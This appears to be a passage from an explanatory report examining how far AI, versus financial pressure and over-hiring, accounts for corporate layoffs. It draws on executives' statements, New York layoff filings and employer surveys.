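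Financial pressure and AI can also contribute to layoffs together. A company that must save money may cut the jobs that its managers think AI can cover. Block's founder, Jack Dorsey, cited improvements in AI models in late 2025, when coding agents did get much better. The Intuit chief executive's denial needs the same scrutiny as the other explanations, since blaming AI might alarm the remaining staff. None of the three totals shows how many software engineers lost their jobs.

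Some large, growing employers also cut jobs, apparently to trim bureaucracy rather than because of AI. Fortune (2026) gives the examples of Amazon, which cut 14,000 jobs, and the chip-equipment maker ASML, which cut 1,700.

### Who gains from blaming AI

A chief executive who blames AI for layoffs can present the company as efficient and modern, while one who blames weak sales or over-hiring has to admit a mistake. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey by the website Resume Templates in which 59 per cent of American hiring managers said they emphasised AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it was better received than financial constraints. They also quote a Forrester analyst, J. P. Gownder, who says that nine out of ten times, companies planning layoffs they attribute to AI tell him they have no tested AI application ready to do the work.

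Investors are an important audience for these explanations. Forrester's *Is AI Coming For Your Team Next?* describes how Hewlett Packard Enterprise's finance chief justified 2,500 job cuts by promising them a "leaner, faster, and more competitive organization." The company had already deployed AI agents in its finance department, so AI may really have caused some of the cuts.

Companies also have reason to avoid the subject because other audiences may object. Siemiatkowski recalls that people were angry when Klarna announced what its chatbot could do. Blaming AI in a legal filing could also attract attention from politicians, unions and lawyers, and a false statement in a filing carries more risk than one made on a podcast.

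Companies behave differently in filings. In March 2025 New York became the first American state to ask employers whether AI had contributed to the plant closings and mass layoffs that they must report. More than 160 companies filed notices in the first full year, and none said it had. Narayanan and Kapoor learned from the state's labour department that only the coffee company Nespresso had said so by late May 2026. Its notice covered 46 of about 25,000 workers, or 0.2 per cent.

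If the answers are honest, AI caused almost none of the large layoffs in New York. But an employer may reasonably leave the box blank when AI was one of several causes, or when managers cut jobs because of what they expect AI to do later. The notices also don't cover unfilled vacancies or contracts that a company lets lapse, so a loss like that of Klarna's 700 agents could have happened in New York without any notice being filed.

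Adding up the layoffs that companies publicly blame on AI would not answer the question either. The total would be too high if many companies blamed AI for cuts they made for other reasons, and too low if many kept quiet about AI. It would also ignore recruitment, so a company that laid off 1,000 service agents and hired 1,000 engineers would add 1,000 to the total. Even an accurate count of layoffs would miss most of the change if employers mainly respond to AI by hiring fewer people, as the Copilot study found.

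### What executives expect

Many of the job cuts that executives attribute to AI are based on what they expect it to do. A *Harvard Business Review* survey of more than 1,000 executives around the world, published in January 2026 and cited by Narayanan and Kapoor, found that 21 per cent had made large cuts in anticipation of AI and another 39 per cent had made small or moderate ones. Only 2 per cent had made large cuts because of AI they had already put to use.

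The survey counts executives, so it cannot show how many jobs were lost, and the 2 per cent figure leaves out smaller cuts that followed real use of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor think the tenfold gap shows that executives believe exaggerated stories about AI. Some executives may have been early, because coding agents in particular improved a great deal during 2026. The answers are also evidence about expected demand, because an executive who expected cheaper work to bring in far more business would have little reason to cut staff in advance.

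Cutting jobs early may also make AI less useful. Researchers writing in Fortune (2026) analysed millions of job reviews by employees, thousands of financial reports, and hundreds of announcements of AI investments and layoffs. They found that layoffs turn the remaining staff against AI, and that employees' attitude to AI is one of the strongest predictors of how productive a firm becomes with it. This is weaker evidence than an experiment, because troubled firms may have both unhappy staff and poor results for other reasons.

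Forty-one per cent of companies worldwide told the World Economic Forum that they expected AI to reduce their workforce within five years, according to Fortune (2025). Companies can do this by not replacing people who leave, as Klarna plans to. In research that SIEPR cites, human resources executives see AI's effect more in merged roles and avoided hiring than in layoffs.

Some employers report hiring because of AI. In the US Census Bureau's nationally representative survey, 5 per cent of businesses reported any effect of AI on employment, with as many reporting gains as losses. In a Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta survey, 80 per cent of executives said that AI had not yet changed their headcount or improved productivity. IBTimes UK reports that Ford has recruited experienced engineers after finding limits to its automated systems, but this is another case of AI saving less work than planned.

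The Census result counts firms of every size equally, so it does not mean that jobs gained equal jobs lost. If ten small firms each hired one person and ten large ones each cut a hundred, gains and losses would look balanced despite a net loss of 990 jobs. Firms also cannot see how their own growth affects competitors. A shop that answers customers faster with AI may win business from a rival and hire two more agents, while the rival lets five go and blames weak sales.
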